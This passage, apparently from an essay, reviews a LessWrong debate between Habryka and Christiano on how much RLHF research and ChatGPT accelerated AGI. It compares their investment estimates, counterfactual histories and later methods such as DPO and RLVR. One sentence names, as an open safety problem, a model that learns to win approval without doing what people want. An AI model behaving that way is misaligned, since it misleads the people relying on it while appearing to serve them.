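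$500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of this amount to reach $10 billion. Habryka found that share reasonable because he considered ChatGPT by far the biggest AI product in years. He later raised his estimate of its impact by half, after analysts at UBS estimated that it had become the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion is only 2–5% of $200–500 billion, which he was probably happy to accept. He also corrected his own objection. The variances of independent causes add up, but the sizes of their effects don't, because many of the effects cancel out. If a hundred such causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total swing is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion. So $10 billion for one cause isn't absurd, even if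 many others are equally important.

Another commenter doubted that companies could spend such sums. If each new employee costs $300,000 in salary and twice as much in equipment, $50 billion pays for about 55,000 people, a large part of the workforce of a company like Google. The commenter guessed that the major companies together would invest about $50 billion in 2023. A smaller total makes it harder to believe that ChatGPT added $10 billion, but if it did, the addition would matter more because it would be a larger share of the total.

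The two then estimated how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI). Christiano thought 2–5% more investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI, so he thought it was perhaps three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

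By a rough calculation, the industry spends two to five per cent of a year's investment in about one to two and a half weeks. If that multiplier makes each dollar count three to five times, the range becomes roughly 3 to 13 weeks, which covers much of the gap between the two estimates.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion, later raised by half | $10 billion is plausible if investment is counted broadly |
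| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least half | Small, since supervised training would have done nearly as well |

Habryka and Christiano disagree more about RLHF than about ChatGPT. Their estimates of how much ChatGPT brought AGI forward differ by a factor of four to eight. Habryka attributes half of his estimate, or four to eight weeks, to RLHF. Christiano gave no figure for RLHF's share, but if it were a tenth, RLHF would have brought AGI forward by less than three days, and the two estimates for RLHF would differ by a factor of 20 or more.

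Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote about his own contribution. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 placed him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He accepted that this is in some sense a large effect for one person and shouldn't be dismissed. But he didn't think that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did major harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks.

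Both men made clear that all these estimates are guesses. The estimates also leave out some effects that are hard to express in weeks. Habryka worried that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the AI race, and that regulation would be harder to pass with Google and Microsoft both committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that a sudden wave of AI products might make the public want regulation.

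### Whether others would have built it

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He said that his team worked on it before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done so once it did. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing what GPT-3 could do, so Christiano expected that he would have built RLHF or something equally good. If companies had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

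Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. He wrote that the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

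The history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives each of them some support. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so the idea was not obvious to everyone. A 2017 attempt with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products, and some team members later developed InstructGPT.

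InstructGPT therefore descends directly from research motivated by safety. But the main obstacle in 2017 was that language models were weak. Once GPT-3 existed, a company had much more reason to try training it on customers' preferences, and the idea was easier to think of. Without the safety research, a delay of several months, or a year or two, seems more plausible than nobody thinking of it at all.

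Another commenter argued that if others would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner or in a different way, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply also limits his own defence, because if RLHF arrived only a little earlier thanks to him, safety researchers gained only a little extra time to study its failures.

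He conceded that this extra time was worth less than he had hoped. He had wanted to build on RLHF with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He had expected these methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He found the most compelling argument against his work to be that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models.

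### Leaving RLHF to product teams

Other people on LessWrong had similarly argued that safety researchers should study the problems RLHF won't solve, such as a model that learns to win approval without doing what people actually want. They reasoned that there are few safety researchers, and that companies will develop RLHF by default because they have to get their products to do what customers want.

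According to the reply, this was a good rule of thumb with some exceptions. RLHF might matter enough for safety to be worth working on even if others were doing so too. Safety researchers might also pursue versions that a company wouldn't bother with. Redwood Research, for example, tried to make its reward model's error rate extremely low, which matters for preventing rare disasters but much less for an ordinary chatbot. Another point in the reply was that ten years earlier, people working on alignment had despaired of writing human values into a reward function by hand. If companies now routinely learned a reward from people's judgements, and safety researchers had made that happen sooner, this was progress.

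This argument is weaker for 2017 than for 2023. By 2023, companies had strong reasons to pay for RLHF, so a safety researcher who worked on ordinary versions of it added little. In 2017, few people were working on it, so each researcher had more influence over when RLHF arrived and bears more responsibility for any benefits and any acceleration.

### What later methods add

Research since 2023 has partly supported Christiano's view that supervised training works "nearly as well" as RLHF. Supervised training on 1,000 examples worked well in *LIMA*, but PPO still did better in Dubois and colleagues' comparison, so his view is probably fair for ordinary requests. Neither experiment tested Habryka's main worry, how a chatbot behaves when the public tries to break it.

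Developers have also found simpler ways of using preferences, such as DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, so they might not have found it when they did without the earlier research. DPO is therefore only weak evidence that the world could have managed without RLHF.

RLVR extends RLHF to problems with checkable answers. RLHF may have sped up progress by bringing RLVR about sooner, an effect that neither Christiano nor Habryka included in his estimate. To train language models on human preferences, OpenAI had to build software for running reinforcement learning on large models and learn how to keep the training stable, and both are useful for training reasoning models. But rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems is a fairly obvious idea, and companies with capable base models had strong reasons to try it even without RLHF. If the earlier work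 saved them even a few months, that would exceed Christiano's whole estimate for ChatGPT.
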